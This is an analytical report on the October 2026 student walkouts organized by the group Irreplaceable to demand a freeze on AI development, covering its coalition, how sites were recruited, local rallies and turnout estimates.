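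The national message put extinction first. "The people building AI say it could kill us all," Irreplaceable wrote, before accusing the same people of "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate, and surveilling our communities." It promised that the public would not sacrifice "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" to AI profits. Each partner could find its own cause in that list, such as "our backyards" for opponents of data centers and "our lives" for Evitable and Stop the AI Race.

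The groups behind these two sets of concerns have a common opponent. That is enough for a protest, because a nurse and an AI researcher can both sincerely demonstrate outside OpenAI, but it helps less in writing a law, because a halt to AI development would affect the people in the crowd very differently.

A halt would directly address the fear of extinction, provided that it covered frontier AI and other countries stopped too. It would help a computer science student less. Coding tools would stop improving, but employers could still adopt the existing ones and replace junior programmers. Someone with a high electricity bill would benefit only if companies built fewer data centers as a result. Companies build them partly to train new models, but running existing models for hundreds of millions of users also takes a great deal of power. The senior who worried about essays would get almost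 nothing, because the chatbots that write them would still be available and schools would still have to deal with them.

Congress could satisfy much of what National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch had asked for by passing strict rules on hospital software, deepfakes and data centers' electricity rates, while companies continued to build more powerful models. Those organizations might then leave the coalition, just as an individual supporter might leave once their electricity bill comes down.

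The alliance could last anyway. Rapid AI development contributes to both kinds of harm, and a slower industry would give workers time to retrain, regulators time to test hospital tools, and safety researchers more time for their work. The groups also share an interest in federal power over AI companies, because an agency that could halt a dangerous model could probably inspect an ordinary one too. But the argument about speed supports a slowdown better than a freeze, since a nurse could be content with hospital tools that arrived slowly and worked.

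### The trouble with quoting executives

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns for net neutrality and against facial recognition, was not on the partner list. It took up the same problem on September 14, in the week when company leaders' warnings dominated the news. The title of its *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) summarizes its position. The group observed that AI "doomerism" was going mainstream and that the heads of frontier companies had "ratcheted up their rhetoric" about the danger of their own technology.

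Irreplaceable quoted Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on its walkout page as testimony, reasoning that people who profit from AI would not call it dangerous unless they had to. Lawyers give weight to an admission against interest for the same reason. But a warning can also serve the speaker's interests. An executive who calls a product powerful enough to end civilization also tells investors that it is powerful, and rules written in a panic may suit the companies that can afford to comply.

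A campaigner can use the warnings while distrusting the executives, as the title of the statement recommends. The danger does not depend on Altman's sincerity, and several of the people Irreplaceable quoted were researchers with less to gain than a chief executive. But Irreplaceable's approach risks giving executives who help establish the problem a claim to help write the solution. Irreplaceable insisted that the public decide the future of AI partly to guard against that.

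### Andrew Ng and the charge of choosing fears by polling

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, had already attacked the mixing of arguments. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in his newsletter, he wrote that he respected anyone who sincerely believed AI might cause human extinction, though he deeply disagreed. He objected to organizations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI."

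Ng cited a large study in which a British group tested alarming messages about AI. By his account, the claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed to persuade the public. Warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng expected a "flood" of arguments on these grounds.

Ng called AI-enabled warfare alarming and any loss of jobs tragic, but he thought campaigners exaggerated some of their concerns. He argued that data centers are very efficient for the work they do, so obstructing them would hurt the environment. He also said that some companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were blaming AI for layoffs it had not caused. He gave no figures for either claim in the letter. His point about layoffs concerns the companies' honesty and does not answer the student at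 SUNY Purchase, who worried about jobs that would no longer exist by graduation.

Ng's main comparison was with nuclear power. He wrote that oil companies spread fear of it for years, which led to fewer nuclear plants, more carbon dioxide and millions of early deaths from air pollution. Irreplaceable's main precedent also came from the nuclear age, but it was the campaign against nuclear weapons, in which public fear pushed governments toward restraint. Which comparison fits depends on how dangerous AI is, and neither history can settle that dispute.

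The letter does not mention Irreplaceable, and there is no evidence that the group or its partners used the British study. Ng's charge can still be tested against them by his own standard, which is whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes "whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment."

Most of the partners' complaints clearly came from their own work, not from a survey. Nurses were protesting about hospital software two years before the walkout, and Food & Water Watch opposed data centers because it has always worked on water and energy. A coalition of such groups will have a mixed list of grievances even if nobody has tested any messages.

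Irreplaceable wanted to prevent dangerous superintelligence but planned to recruit people through everyday complaints, which is close to what Ng described. It was still open about extinction, the message that had failed in the polling he cited, and gave it the most prominent place on its walkout page. It did not mention warfare in its list of what AI companies were already doing. A group guided only by that polling would have dropped extinction and might have led with warfare.

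No organizer of the walkout appears to have answered Ng directly. The closest thing to a reply is the passage where Irreplaceable lists the harms together and accuses the companies of "racing ahead anyway." On that view, a long list is not suspicious, because one industry is causing all the harms and people naturally object first to the ones that affect them.

That answers the charge of insincerity fairly well. Every campaign chooses which true complaint to put first, including campaigns for faster AI development, and this is deceptive only when campaigners hide their purpose or don't believe their own claims. It doesn't answer Ng's other objection, that alarm leads to bad rules. A sincere coalition can still ask for the wrong thing, and a halt prompted by electricity bills might be badly designed for preventing extinction, or for lowering the bills.

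## How more than 50 sites were recruited and coordinated

A national organization could become a partner by lending its name, but every walkout needed someone local to choose a place and persuade people to come. At the start of September, Irreplaceable advertised for paid organizers to find these people on more than 100 campuses. By mid-October it was also asking for volunteers on its website. The walkout page changed a lot in the last week.

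### From a petition to a map

In late August, Irreplaceable's home page did not yet mention a walkout and offered visitors little to do except donate or join a text-message list. The group told people who joined to expect "voter contact, donation asks, and informational messages." The list gave the group a quick way to reach supporters, but joining it did not commit them to do anything.

The "Freeze AI Now" petition followed, probably in September. Signing it was easy and committed nobody to protesting. People who meant to take part on October 20 had a separate sign-up form. That form's web address also ends in "petition," perhaps because someone at Irreplaceable made the form by copying an earlier one.

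On October 14, the two main buttons on the walkout page led to these forms. "Sites are being confirmed now," Irreplaceable wrote, promising to tell everyone who signed up which site was nearest. Collecting names before announcing places can help organizers find hosts. If 40 people at one university sign up, an organizer can ask them for help finding a host there. But it also leaves those people little time to learn where to go and bring their friends, and the walkout was six days away.

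By October 16, Irreplaceable had replaced the two buttons with "Host a new walkout" and "Find a walkout near you." The second led to a map and a list of 22 sites, followed by another invitation to host for people who saw nothing nearby. Hosts registered through Mobilize, a platform that many progressive campaigns use to list events and sign people up. The hosting link went straight to a form for creating an event, and the invitation did not require hosts to belong to a partner group. Mobilize lets organizations review volunteers' events before publishing them, but it is unconfirmed whether Irreplaceable did so.

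All 22 entries said "Details coming soon" instead of giving a time and meeting point. They also shared one sign-up link, so a student in Arkansas and a resident of Portland, Maine, would have reached the same Mobilize event. The national team was apparently still collecting names centrally, and would have had to pass them to hosts or contact participants itself. Hosts could have seen who was coming and sent their own reminders if each site had its own Mobilize page.

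The shared link also makes the list weaker evidence of local preparation, because Irreplaceable could add a campus before anyone there had chosen a meeting place.

### Recruiting at MIT

At MIT, organizers seem to have added the walkout to a workshop series they had already planned. By September 5, the university's Office of Religious, Spiritual, and Ethical Life had listed a session for October 13. The calendar notice, MIT's *Radius Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), describes a series about influencing AI policy and does not mention a walkout. By October 5, a sign-up form for the same session, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, included an invitation to help organize one. The September notice said a full description would follow, so the organizers may already have had the walkout in mind.

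They also dropped the "3.5% rule," which they had cited as encouragement in September, claiming that action by this share of a population had "always led to serious political change." The rule comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, and Chenoweth later identified exceptions. It is weak evidence about campaigns to regulate an industry. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people.

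The sign-up form shows how the organizers expected to reach people. They asked where participants had heard about the workshop and listed posters, emails from Radius (the MIT program behind the series) or other groups, announcements to graduate students, word of mouth and "dormspam," MIT's term for mass emails to its dormitories, but not social media. They welcomed staff and faculty as well as students, and asked who might want to join an "action network" after the workshop, possibly in a leadership role.

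This kind of recruiting is slow, but it works for finding a few people willing to run an event. Anyone who volunteered at the workshop would have had only a week to prepare. MIT was on the national list three days after the workshop, but the organizers had been planning to take part since at least October 5. The workshop may therefore have added helpers to a walkout that was already going ahead.

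### What the national team provided and what it left to hosts

Irreplaceable provided the date, demand and name for every site, along with a sign-up website. Local organizers could make other decisions. In Boston, where the Massachusetts AI Action Network was the local sponsor, organizers had settled on the State House from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. by October 18, according to Boston 25 News. Two days earlier, Irreplaceable's list had given no time or meeting point for any of the five Boston-area campuses on it. Either organizers made the local plan that weekend or the national website had not yet been updated.

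The division of labor makes sense for a small national staff, since a new organization could hardly have learned the local details for 50 places in a few weeks. A student knows when classes change and which administrator to ask about a protest. A Boston group can find out whether a rally at the State House needs a permit and knows which local speakers will draw a crowd.

In return, hosts became part of a national protest. News 12 reported that students at SUNY Purchase and Fordham were joining a "nationwide movement." A few dozen students protesting alone would have had a harder time getting television coverage.

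The groups were called sponsors, but Boston 25 News did not report whether either one paid for signs, sound equipment or transport.

Some hosts probably also had help from Irreplaceable's paid organizers, which would have been most useful to those who had never run a protest. It is unknown whether that help reached people who signed up to host in the last four days, or whether hosts received a written guide, training calls or money.

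Irreplaceable, the national group, was directly involved in San Francisco, where Jeremy Ornstein led the rally. KQED credited it with organizing the rallies elsewhere too, and News 12 described the protest as organized nationally by Irreplaceable, naming no local organizer at either New York campus. These reports do not show that Irreplaceable's staff ran each rally, because a reporter might reasonably credit the national organizer for events that local people had mostly arranged.

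The publicity in Massachusetts probably came from a single source. On October 20, WHYN, a radio station in Springfield, about 90 miles west of Boston, carried a notice of the rally titled *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Its sentence about what the speakers would discuss matches one that Boston 25 News had published two days earlier, except for a comma. Both outlets may have used the same press release, or WHYN may have taken the sentence from the earlier report. Either way, the WHYN notice does not independently confirm that report. If there was a press release, either sponsor could have written it.

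### The list of October 16

The 22 sites were in 12 states and Washington, DC. Nineteen were campuses, and three were what Irreplaceable called community walkouts, which were listed for a town or city.

| Area | Sites on the list |
|---|---|
| Greater Boston | Boston University, Northeastern, UMass Boston, MIT, Wellesley |
| Maryland and Washington, DC | Johns Hopkins, University of Maryland (College Park and Baltimore County), Salisbury, George Washington |
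| Elsewhere in the Northeast | Brown, University of Rhode Island, Rutgers, University of Pittsburgh, Portland, Maine (community) |
| Midwest | University of Michigan, Wayne State, University of Wisconsin |
| South and Oklahoma | University of Arkansas, University of Central Oklahoma, New Orleans (community), Leesburg, Georgia (community) |

Fifteen of the 22 were in the first three areas, and ten were in Greater Boston or around Washington and Maryland. These clusters could reflect an active local group, a paid organizer's territory or students who knew one another.

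The list included Leesburg, a town of a few thousand people in southwest Georgia, but no site in Atlanta. A national team is unlikely to have started with Leesburg, so someone in or near the town most likely volunteered. The list also included the universities of Michigan and Wisconsin, the kind of large campus to which Irreplaceable would have wanted to assign a paid organizer. The list therefore fits the planned mix of chosen and self-registered campuses, though it doesn't show which sites were chosen and which registered themselves.

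The list had no entries for California, New York or Florida, the three most obvious gaps given where protests later took place. It ran alphabetically from Arkansas to Wisconsin, so these states were not missing because the end was cut off.

As with Florida A&M, the other missing sites may have been late additions, or their organizers may never have registered them. The open invitation to host made late additions easy, and there were some in Boston, where Boston 25 News named Harvard and Tufts on October 18, though neither had been on the list two days earlier. But the San Francisco rally probably did not depend on a volunteer finding the website at the last minute.

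The list may also have left out the best-prepared sites. Irreplaceable's page showed the message "Loading the walkouts…" beside the map, which suggests that it retrieved some events from a database after opening. If events with a confirmed time and place had their own Mobilize pages, the website could have loaded those separately, leaving the 22 as the sites that still lacked details. That would explain why all 22 had the same note and link. This is only a guess about how the page worked, but it is a reason not to treat 22 as the total on October 16.

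### Sites, cities and gatherings

KQED reported, without citing a source for the number, that activists rallied "across 50 U.S. cities and college campuses." A reporter at one rally could not have counted the others, so the figure probably came from Irreplaceable. The group's list is also made up of cities and campuses, which suggests that 50 was a count of sites.

"50 cities" is a larger claim than "50 sites," because one city can have several sites. The 22 sites of October 16 were in only 19 cities and towns, with three in Boston and two in Baltimore. If students from all five Boston-area campuses went to the State House, there would have been at most 18 separate rallies. In the same proportions, 50 sites would mean about 43 cities and 41 rallies.

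Those figures are only an illustration, since Boston may have been unusual. By October 18, organizers there expected students from seven campuses at a single rally. If students elsewhere also combined their protests, the number of rallies would be lower. But students leaving class at seven campuses could fairly count as seven walkouts, even if they all went to the same rally. Wellesley College is about 15 miles from the State House, so for its students the walkout and the rally would have been separate events.

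Local reporting confirms far fewer than 50.

| Place | On the October 16 list? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outside OpenAI | No | KQED reported and photographed the rally |
| SUNY Purchase | No | News 12 reported the walkout and quoted students |
| Fordham University, New York City | No | News 12 reported the walkout and quoted a student |
| Florida A&M University, Tallahassee | No | White reported the walkout |
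| Los Angeles | No | KQED mentioned a rally in passing |
| Massachusetts State House, Boston | Yes, through five of the seven campuses | Boston 25 News and WHYN announced the rally in advance |

The first four are firmly established. Los Angeles is likely, but the evidence is a brief mention by a San Francisco newsroom. The two Boston notices give a detailed plan, which is good evidence that organizers intended to hold the rally, but not of how many people came. KQED also mentioned rallies in New York and Florida, but these may be the ones News 12 and White covered, so counting them again could inflate the total.

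The October 16 list included none of the four firmly established protests, so it missed real events, which gives the larger figure some support. Adding Los Angeles, Harvard, Tufts and those four protests to the original 22 sites gives 29 named sites, 21 short of 50. A campaign with paid organizers, national partners and an open sign-up form could plausibly have had that many more, but the total still depends on places that none of these reports names.

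The list has the opposite problem, since a listed site did not necessarily hold a protest. A volunteer could register and find that nobody else wanted to come, or an administrator could refuse permission. Local newsrooms ignore many small campus protests, so the lack of a television report from Salisbury or Edmond, Oklahoma, is weak evidence that no students walked out there. Campus newspapers are more likely to have covered a walkout.

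It is believable that Irreplaceable organized or listed about 50 sites, but less likely that these were 50 separate cities or rallies. Even 50 would be well below the group's early target of more than 100 campuses, especially since some of the sites were towns rather than campuses.

Outsiders can't easily count the sites in a day of action spread over many places. When the climate group 350.org held one in 2009, it collected photographs from local organizers to document more than 5,000 events around the world. A similar collection from October 20, with the location and host of each event, would settle most questions about whether the walkout had more than 50 sites.

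## Local organizers in Boston and other cities, and what followed

The Boston protest is the best documented of the October 20 protests. Its local sponsor, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, was advertising meetings months before Irreplaceable launched. Nine days after the rally, the network signed a public letter alongside the state's largest teachers union.

### How the Massachusetts network began

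By May 2026, MA AI Action was inviting "fellow Bostonians who care about the future of AI" to a meetup in Cambridge. The meetup was open to experts and beginners, who would learn about developments in AI regulation, then write to and call their representatives. By June the group was also advertising a one-hour workshop at the Boston Public Library to "define our vision and next steps." The event page listed four people as going, though others may have attended without registering.

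MA AI Action was almost certainly an early name for the Massachusetts AI Action Network. The library invitation from MA AI Action links to the same website that Boston 25 News gave for the network in October. The group therefore had a website, a mailing list and at least a few active members before Irreplaceable existed. Irreplaceable did not create the group, though it may have given it money or a paid organizer for the walkout.

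The group wanted AI to be "democratic, accountable" and useful to everyone, and wanted the people who would live with the technology to have "a real say" in how companies develop it. The invitations didn't mention a freeze or human extinction. The first of Irreplaceable's August aims, "a say," is similar to the Massachusetts wording, which came first, but the phrase is common enough that neither group needed to borrow it.

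The network was still defining its vision in June, but in October it was sponsoring a rally for a national halt. The warnings from AI researchers in September may have changed its members' minds. Or they may have cared mainly about public control and accepted the national slogan because it came with a date, publicity and a reason for students to attend. The same person hosted both early meetups, but it is unclear who led the network by October, how many members it had or who paid for its work.

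### State campaigns at MIT

Students at MIT could get involved in Massachusetts AI policy before anyone publicly invited them to walk out. On September 25, the university's Office of Religious, Spiritual, and Ethical Life held a lunchtime workshop on three state campaigns. In the notice for *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, the organizers described the campaigns this way:

- **Amendment 471:** Pass a proposal that, in the organizers' view, had the strongest language on AI regulation in the country.
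- **ChatGPT in state government:** Demand transparency and citizen oversight after Governor Maura Healey rolled out the chatbot across the executive branch in February, with the public "getting no say."
- **State AI laws:** Persuade Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to drop a draft bill that would override such laws for three years.

These campaigns all targeted politicians whom a Massachusetts resident could reasonably expect to influence, which made them better practice for new activists than a demand addressed to all of Congress. None of them asked for a halt to AI development.

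Trahan's bill had already caused a larger fight. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), federal law would govern the development of AI models under the plan, while states would keep authority over how people use them. State Senator Michael Moore joined lawmakers from elsewhere in warning that the plan could gut Massachusetts consumer protections, including privacy laws. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the part that would override state laws. The group was far more evenly split between the parties than Irreplaceable's coalition ever was.

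In September, the MIT organizers opposed the proposed limit on state laws, which Axios called a "freeze." In October, they promoted the walkout's call for a different freeze. The two positions are consistent in that both would restrict AI companies, but the first would leave states free to write the rules, while the walkout asked Congress to take charge. If Congress passed a weak law that overrode stricter state ones, Massachusetts activists could end up worse off than before.

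The Massachusetts AI Action Network may have helped run the workshops, but this is unconfirmed. The "action network" on the organizers' October sign-up form could have been this one or a new campus group. If it was the same network, the workshops would help explain how it grew from a library meeting to a rally with students from several universities. The workshops were also open to faculty, and *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026) reported on October 19 that professors as well as students were planning the walkout. How the organizers reached people at Harvard, Tufts and the other campuses is unknown.

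### The State House rally

Boston 25 News, the public broadcaster GBH and a Springfield radio station announced the protest between October 18 and October 20. The organizers told Boston 25 News that they expected workers and other community members to join students and professors.

Dozens of people came and called on the government to freeze frontier AI, according to *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026), a State House News Service report in the Athol Daily News. Irreplaceable's slogan was not limited to frontier AI. The protesters in Boston may have used a more careful version of the demand, or the reporter may have added the word "frontier" for clarity. Either way, a freeze on frontier AI is closer to the Sanders-Casar bill than to a halt on all AI development.

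Matt Bach, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, spoke about AI in education on the State House steps, with students on either side. "Our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors," Bach said, and called for "educators, not ed tech" and "schools, not screens." Bach argued that teachers had to go beyond "guidelines and guardrails" and that "AI literacy" was code for "more ed tech subservience."

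This complaint differed from the one on the protesters' signs and in their slogan. Like the nurses' complaint about hospital software, it was about products that would stay on sale during a freeze. Bach was also unimpressed by guardrails, which were the purpose of the pause, according to KQED. Good federal guardrails might therefore satisfy many of the protesters but not Bach.

Bach's speech does not show that the union supported a freeze, but the invitation was still an achievement for the local organizers. Irreplaceable had planned to bring teachers into its coalition in 2027, and the only union on its partner list represented nurses. Bach leads a state organization, so the connection probably came through people in Massachusetts, though the national team could have helped.

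The number of students is harder to judge. Organizers counted ten participating Boston campuses, three more than they had named two days earlier. The original seven alone enroll well over 100,000 students. If 80 people had come to the State House, all of them students, the campuses would have sent an average of eight each. The true average was probably lower, since at least one person there was a union president and the organizers had invited many other non-students.

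Eight people from a campus can be enough to start a student group, but most of their classmates would not have noticed the walkout. More students may have left class but stayed on campus, particularly at Wellesley, which is far from the State House. For the Massachusetts AI Action Network, the rally was still a big improvement on the spring.

### San Francisco

The San Francisco rally had more experienced organizers and a more obvious target. Irreplaceable led it, with a speaker from Stop the AI Race, which had already planned a march to OpenAI's offices in March.

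Although a national campaign backed the rally, it drew about two dozen people, no more than Torrez had reported outside Dreamforce in September. The weekday date may have kept people with jobs away, though Dreamforce's last day was also a weekday.

KQED called the participants "Bay Area activists" and did not describe students leaving a campus. OpenAI's office, in the city's southeastern Bayview district, is some distance from the main universities. The event was probably a conventional rally by people who already opposed the AI industry, held on the same day as the student walkouts. Only two dozen people took part, but the location gave the national protest a photograph outside the company that makes ChatGPT.

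### New York

The clearly documented protests in New York were at schools. News 12 reported that the dozens of students who walked out at SUNY Purchase came from different majors. The size of the Fordham walkout is unknown.

High school students also took part. *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026), an article on the news site Truthout, appeared with a New York Daily News photograph of students from LaGuardia High School. According to the caption, they rallied outside Lincoln Center on October 20 to demand an AI freeze. LaGuardia is a public arts school next door to Lincoln Center, so the site was easy for students to reach. The caption does not include the crowd size or the organizers' names.

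Irreplaceable had concentrated on colleges, and its list of sites four days before the walkout included no high schools. The LaGuardia rally suggests that the idea spread beyond the students the group set out to recruit. Most high school students could not vote in the midterms two weeks later, which made them less useful for that part of Irreplaceable's plan, but they had their own reasons to care about AI policy. In early September, News 12 reported that New York City schools had banned student use of generative AI through eighth grade, a ban that did not cover high schools.

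Like LaGuardia, SUNY Purchase is known for the arts, with conservatories for music, dance and theater. The presence of two arts schools may be a coincidence. Young artists have a particular grievance against companies that train models on other people's work, but the Purchase students News 12 quoted talked about coding jobs and essays, and the LaGuardia students' reasons are unknown.

Other people in New York were already campaigning for limits on AI. On October 5, a small group held signs outside City Hall before a city council hearing on AI safety, according to an Associated Press photo caption published by Boston 25 News. There is no evidence that they helped the students two weeks later.

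### San Diego State and the contract with OpenAI

On the same day as the walkout, students at San Diego State University protested at the student union, calling on the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). Their signs also expressed wider concerns about AI.

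The date makes a connection with the walkout likely, but the connection is unconfirmed. San Diego State was not among the 22 sites Irreplaceable listed on October 16, though neither was any other place in California. The students could have joined the national protest and given it a local demand, much as Bach did in Boston, or they could have planned their own event and chosen a day when reporters were likely to be interested in AI.

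Their demand had a practical advantage over the national one. University administrators can cancel or decline to renew a contract without an act of Congress, and students can find those administrators on campus. The cost, about $13 million a year, is also easy to compare with tuition or teaching jobs. Canceling the contract would do almost nothing to slow OpenAI, which earned far more than that from other customers, but it would give students a say over the AI their university buys.

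### Who did the local work

| Place | Local organizers | Turnout | Main local complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Massachusetts AI Action Network | Dozens | AI companies' influence in schools; too little public oversight |
| San Francisco | Irreplaceable, with Stop the AI Race taking part | About two dozen | The power of technology companies; data centers' use of water |
| SUNY Purchase | Unidentified | Dozens | Entry-level jobs and learning |
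| Fordham | Unidentified | Unknown | Lack of regulation |
| LaGuardia High School | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown |
| San Diego State (link to walkout unconfirmed) | Students | Unknown | The university system's contract with OpenAI |

Groups that already worked on AI were visible at the two big-city rallies. The Boston group was local and was not on the national partner list, while the San Francisco group was a listed partner and worked alongside Irreplaceable.

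The students at the New York schools may have acted on their own. But a paid organizer from Irreplaceable, a campus climate club or a chapter of another partner group could also have spent weeks helping a student at Purchase without meeting a television reporter. The clearest hint that an established group from outside AI politics was involved comes from Florida A&M, where Dream Defenders had some connection with the walkout.

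At least one of the 22 partners' local chapters probably helped somewhere. Sunrise Movement and Campus Climate Network both organize students, and their members could have hosted walkouts without using the organization's name. But in the places with good reporting, no partner other than Stop the AI Race clearly took a leading part. The organizers and participants at Michigan, Brown, Maryland and Wisconsin, all on the October 16 list, remain unconfirmed.

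### Small crowds in many places

The Athol Daily News reported that organizers counted more than 45 walkouts in 31 states. If that total included the ten Boston campuses and all of them joined the State House rally, there were about 36 separate gatherings. If each drew 25 to 60 people, national turnout would have been between 900 and 2,200. This is a rough illustration based on the few crowds that reporters described. Events that reporters did not cover may well have been smaller, though a single large rally in Los Angeles or New York could have raised the total considerably.

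A few thousand people would be a weak display of public anger for a group that hoped to bring "millions" into its movement in 2026, and a tiny crowd compared with the 1982 Central Park rally that Irreplaceable held up as a precedent. The organizers' choice of figures fits a small turnout. They told the State House News Service how many walkouts, states and campuses there were, whereas people remember the 1982 rally for the size of its crowd.

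The walkout is easier to defend as a way to find organizers. Thirty-one states have 62 senators, and a campaign for federal legislation eventually needs active supporters in most of those states. Someone who can persuade 30 classmates to leave a lecture helps such a campaign more than 30 people who sign a petition. A two-month-old organization that found such a person in even half of its locations would have made a good start.

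That success depends on whether the hosts formed groups that kept meeting, which would make October 20 the beginning of a network. If they went back to their coursework instead, Irreplaceable gained a list of names and some news coverage. The number of hosts who stayed involved is unknown, as is Irreplaceable's own assessment of the day.

### From October 21 to early December

The Massachusetts network soon turned to a much narrower demand. On October 29, it joined a letter asking Attorney General Andrea Campbell to set up a unit to investigate technology companies and take them to court. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and the Parabola Center for Law and Policy organized the letter. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, Progressive Massachusetts and parents' groups also signed, as did the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in a personal capacity. Their press release appeared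 on the same web page as Progressive Mass' *Letter on a Hearing on the Joint Rules* (2026).

The money would come from a settlement in which Meta, the owner of Instagram, agreed in August to pay a group of states $17 billion over child safety on its platforms. Massachusetts reportedly secured at least $366 million of it. Campbell had asked the groups how to spend the state's share, and they proposed using some of it to hire lawyers, experts and consultants to enforce the state's consumer protection law.

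AI was a small part of the request. The groups listed five kinds of business practice for the unit to address. One was "the forced adoption of generative AI," and the other four concerned problems such as addictive design, the misuse of personal data and deceptive gaming platforms. The phrase about AI fits Bach's complaint about schools and the MIT workshop's complaint about ChatGPT in state government, but it has little to do with stopping companies from training more powerful models.

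The letter was more likely to succeed than the freeze because it went to an official who had asked for ideas, had money to spend and could act without Congress. It also brought the network and the teachers union together for the second time in nine days, which suggests that Bach's speech was more than a one-time favor. But Fairplay and the Parabola Center led this effort, and Progressive Mass's list of signers did not include Irreplaceable or any of its 22 partners.

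A protest in New York on November 11 was also about schools. Pak (2026) reported in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* that about 50 people rallied outside Google's offices on Washington Street. They objected to a new Google policy that would cut schools off from its search engine if they turned off its AI features. A coalition called A.I. Moratorium for NYC Schools organized the rally, and people held similar ones that day in Chicago, Boulder, Durham and other cities.

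New York Communities for Change, a partner in the October walkout, was present. So was Schools Beyond Screens, which had four Massachusetts chapters among the signers of the letter to Campbell. These ties are slight, but they show local groups from the walkout working with a separate movement of parents, teachers and librarians. That movement could organize in several cities on the same day without Irreplaceable, and its New York rally was about twice the size of the one outside OpenAI.

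The New York protesters' message was easier to explain. A parent can see that a school has lost its search engine and knows that Google could restore it the next day. Tara Donnelly, a librarian who belongs to the Chicago Teachers Union's working group on AI, told Williams that students should be able to refuse to use AI. Like the New York demand, hers is modest and doesn't depend on whether future systems might kill everyone.

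Much less is known about what Irreplaceable did after October 20. There is no sign that it held a second national protest before early December or that its 22 partners acted together again. The petition for the Sanders-Casar bill, the follow-up closest to the walkout's demand, came from Action Now, which was not a partner. A different group called for the November 14 AI treaty marches, so they are not evidence that the walkout's coalition held together.
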